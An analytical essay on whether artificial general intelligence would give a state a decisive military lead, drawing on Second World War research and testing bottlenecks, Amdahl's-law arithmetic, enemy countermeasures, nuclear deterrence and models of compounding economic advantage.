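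OSRD tried several methods at once because one might work where another failed. But a million copies of one AI system would not think independently, and if they all make the same mistaken assumption, extra attempts add little. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects an early military AGI to have blind spots of this kind and a motivated enemy to find them.

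The wartime scientists had the advantage in combat data. However good its AI, a state at peace has nothing like the action reports that Morse's group studied, at least about fighting its main rival. Exercises can replace some of them, as when the RAF worked out how to use radar in trials before the war. In his spoken testimony, Mitre urged the government to put AI on the right networks and let the people who would operate it experiment, which would begin to address the lack of combat data.

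Secrecy looks harder to keep than it was in the 1940s. After capturing a 10-centimetre radar, the Germans still had to understand it, design a receiver and build hundreds. Someone who stole a trained AI model could run it as soon as he had enough computers. Aschenbrenner thinks such theft is so likely that the United States would lose its entire lead without much better security.

A rival may be able to discover an innovation independently rather than steal it. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what a cabinet decided, from secrets about the physical world, which anyone clever enough can find. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it to itself for years until others discovered and published the idea. Several countries also developed radar independently in the 1930s. Such rediscoveries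 should come sooner if both sides have capable AI.

### What ten times faster research would save

Suppose a new device takes 24 months from idea to fielding, including 6 months of research. If AI makes research ten times faster, the research takes 0.6 months and the device arrives after 18.6 months. Even instant research would only cut the total to 18 months.

More generally, if research makes up a share *r* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − *r* + *r*/*s*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies the formula to other 24-month projects, again with research ten times faster.

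| Research share | Months of research before | New time to fielding | Months saved | Whole process faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.4 | 21.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 25 percent | 6 | 18.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 percent | 12 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| 75 percent | 18 | 7.8 | 16.2 | 3.1 |
| 90 percent | 21.6 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 5.3 |

The result depends heavily on what counts as research. The proximity fuze took about 17 months from the start of American work to the Navy's decision to produce it, and another 12 to its first success in battle. If all of those 17 months count as research, research would make up well over half the total. But much of that time was spent firing radio valves from guns and digging them up. Better thinking could reduce the number of these tests, but not make each one ten times quicker. With penicillin, most of the growth in supply came after companies had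 built the fermentation tanks.

James Fearon, a political scientist, makes a similar argument about AGI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AGI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to turn it into factories and production processes, and then into something a military can operate. Each step involves thousands of small decisions, and the people involved have conflicting interests and each hold only some of the relevant information.

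Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, expects the military's ability to assimilate AI to matter more than the technology itself. He compared a military that cannot absorb it to someone sitting before a "bounteous feast" with his "jaw wired shut". Much in the wartime record supports his view. London's anti-aircraft guns needed trained crews and a new position as well as new devices, and the Navy's torpedo bureau resisted evidence from a test as simple as firing torpedoes through a fishing net.

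These objections are weaker if AI also speeds up the later stages, as a truly general system should. It could simulate tests, plan production lines and write manuals. Suppose the 24 months are divided equally among research, testing, production and training. If research goes ten times faster, testing twice as fast and production one and a half times as fast, while training stays the same, the total falls to 0.6 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 13.6 months. That is a large gain but far less than tenfold, and training now takes almost half the time.

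Aschenbrenner's more radical answer is that superintelligence would solve robotics and robots would then build more robot factories. He thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible, compared with about 11 percent a year for American output between 1940 and 1945. At 30 percent a year, an economy would double in under three years and the shortage of factories would soon ease. But ordinary factories would have to build the first robots, so the delays in the table apply most to the early years of AGI, when a lead of a year or two is supposed to be decisive.

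In his comparison with the Gulf War, the size of the lead depends heavily on how much of the process AI speeds up. If every stage from idea to trained units became ten times faster, a state that got AGI two years before its rival would make 20 years of progress while the rival made two, giving it a lead of 18 years. If only research became ten times faster, and research was a quarter of the process, the state would make about 2.6 years of progress and lead by about seven months.

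The second figure assumes that each generation of weapons can be developed only after the one before it. AI might skip some generations, for example by designing the fifth from now without building the first four, which would make the lead larger. It is hard to say how many it could skip. Many faults in the Radiation Laboratory's sets appeared only when crews used them, and a designer working several generations ahead would not know about such faults.

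### More ideas than anyone can test

Faster research would also produce more ideas, which matters as much as getting each one sooner. If a laboratory produces two designs a year and a firing range can test four, all the designs get tested. If the laboratory becomes ten times as productive, it produces 20 designs a year, but the range still tests only four. The number of tested designs doubles, and untested designs accumulate. The laboratory can also choose its best four designs to test, which brings some further gain.

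The queue for testing would be shorter if AI could also run the tests. Pruet and colleagues report that people who expect AI to speed up science point to systems that increasingly automate forming hypotheses, running experiments and evaluating the results. Tests are easier to automate for a chemical reaction in a laboratory than for a missile or a submarine.

Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI has sped up science so far, and experts disagree on where the trend leads. They quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. But they also cite two critics, Kapoor and Narayanan, who worry that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would lead researchers to keep those theories for longer.

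### Software and tactics

Software has no factory stage, since a copy costs almost nothing and can reach distant units in seconds. It is also quick to test. Suppose a software fix for a jammed radio takes six weeks to write, two to test, and two more for units to install and trust, or ten weeks in total. If AI makes the writing and testing ten times faster, the total falls to 2.8 weeks, making the whole process 3.6 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for the device that took 24 months.

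This kind of work also suits AI, because a computer can often check the answer. Pruet and colleagues write that AI's rapid progress has so far favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early study of progress on software by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that in March 2025 AI could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person about an hour. The length of task that AI could complete at this success rate had been doubling about every seven months, or more than tripling each year.

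The trend toward AI completing longer tasks gives little reason to expect that AI will stay limited to short, simple software work. But completing longer tasks doesn't necessarily mean doing research faster, and checking a result on a firing range takes longer than checking one on a computer.

Even a change in software can take decades, as it has in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer, which nobody had yet built, break widely used codes. About twenty years later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a competition to find replacements. It issued the first new standards in August 2024.

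The response needed new mathematics, which AI might have found sooner. But Pruet and colleagues point out that even if mathematicians had quickly found replacements they trusted, organizations would have needed many years to adapt to them. Danzig's problem of assimilation therefore arises even in a field that doesn't require new factories.

If a state used AI to find a way to break its rivals' codes and kept it secret, it could read their messages until they changed their systems, much as the Allies did with Enigma. That would come close to the sudden advantage that Mitre describes. But a rival with similar AI might find the same weakness, so the state could not safely assume that only it knew.

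Operations research is the other wartime activity that needed no factory. AI could read every patrol report as it arrived and look for far more patterns than Morse's staff had time for, but it would also find more false ones. If an analyst checks 1,000 factors that have no real effect, using the usual 5 percent test of significance, about 50 will appear to matter. Ruling these out takes a deliberate trial with weeks of real flying, like the one in which Coastal Command's crews switched their radar off in alternate weeks. A commander would also have to accept the advice. Even so, AI seems most likely to give an early advantage through changes in tactics, since they can work with the forces a state already has.

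### An enemy that answers

Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages, but argues that people overstate them because they forget that the opponent will respond. A technology that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, as drones became more important, both sides invested in defences ranging from targeted jamming to simple netting. The U-boats' best answer to radar over the Bay of Biscay was also simple: they stayed underwater.

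Weisiger adds that modern firepower would quickly destroy even excellent machines, so the rate of resupply limits what an AGI can achieve with them. For example, a force that loses 10 percent of its drones and receives 40 new ones every day will settle at about 400, because it then loses 40 a day. Starting with 5,000 only delays this. Better AI might reduce the losses, but at any given loss rate, the eventual size of the force depends on how fast factories can make drones.

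Weisiger's argument is less convincing when the opponent can't counter an innovation in time, as when Germany had no answer to 10-centimetre radar for more than a year. He himself expects the gap between advanced militaries and unprepared ones to widen, and he names cyberattack as the most plausible area for AGI to outperform people by a wide margin. But he points out that even in cyberattack, AGI has no reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to outside networks.

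Whether the opponent has similar AI therefore matters a great deal. In the earlier example, one side fields a new device every 24 months and its enemy takes 6 months to answer each one, so the first side holds the lead a quarter of the time. If both become ten times faster, the device comes every 2.4 months and the answer 0.6 months later, so the first side still leads a quarter of the time. If only the first side becomes faster, it holds the lead continuously, because it fields each new device long before the enemy has answered the last one. A major power with no AI at all is increasingly hard to imagine. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) describe AI as spreading widely and being put to new military and intelligence uses.

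The inventions themselves may also make production more important. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), examines how AI would affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Burdette and his co-authors suggest that the US military look for uses of AI that rely on mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", in which commanders give subordinates an aim and let them choose the method.

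ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes one of the report's examples, in which 950 cheap drones defeat better ones under a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. This is presumably Lanchester's model, in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so 300 opposing drones would each have to be about ten times as effective to match the 950. AI that made cheap drones good enough to fight in large numbers would be an important innovation, but the country with more factories might gain more from it than the country that invented it.

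### The limit set by nuclear weapons

Fearon doubts that any of this would let one nuclear power conquer another. That would require AGI to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough. He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

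Fearon replies that a first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that they all work is 37 percent. With 99.99 percent for each step, it rises to 90 percent, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing cities. Real plans have backups, so these figures understate the attacker's chances, but he could not test by how much.

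The defender can also keep making its weapons harder to find. Fearon lists decoys, weapons hidden in the attacker's own country, and missile submarines in places such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't go. Putting submarines in lakes would make even the tenfold advance in undersea sensing that Pruet and colleagues imagine less useful to the attacker.

The wartime precedent is misleading for conflicts with nuclear-armed states, because the Allies' enemies could not quickly destroy Allied cities. Better radar and better tactics could together make it possible to occupy Germany, but such improvements could not do the same today for North Korea, Fearon's example of a small, poor state that nuclear weapons make very hard to invade. The comparison with 1940–45 fits better where one side has no nuclear weapons, or where two nuclear powers fight over something that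 neither would risk its cities for. Fearon agrees that the first state to exploit AGI might gain in such cases, as Azerbaijan gained territory in Nagorno-Karabakh by adopting drones early.

### Would a lead grow or fade?

AI research differs from wartime radar research because its product can do research, including research on AI. A small lead might therefore grow.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, studies this possibility with a mathematical model of two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and computer hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. But the follower can copy the leader, and new investment takes time.

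Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found two typical outcomes. Either the follower catches up, or the feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead becomes overwhelming. A simpler calculation shows why there can be a threshold. If a 10 percent lead grows by 30 percent a year through feedback and loses 20 percent a year to copying, it becomes a 26 percent lead after ten years. If the two rates are reversed, it shrinks to 3.5 percent. Profits and experience can be enough to make the lead grow, even without AI that rapidly improves itself.

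His model is about economies, not armies, and assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that companies can rely on it. An economic lead would still help a state build weapons in large numbers, but it would not remove the delays in testing and training or make a nuclear-armed rival safe to attack.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI's advantages to arrive gradually and unevenly. Many will probably take years to have an effect, because someone has to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. If so, rivals would have time to notice and respond. But gradual progress does not rule out Sytsma's second outcome, since a lead that grows by 10 percent a year is easy to overlook at first.

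The two views lead to different advice for a country that fears falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prepare to get through the transition safely whatever course it takes, instead of staking everything on winning the race. They recommend making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing, AI-enabled forces. The British could counter Metox quickly because they were already developing a new radar. Sytsma's simulations add a reason to start early, because in them a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small and can do little once self-improving AI has taken hold.
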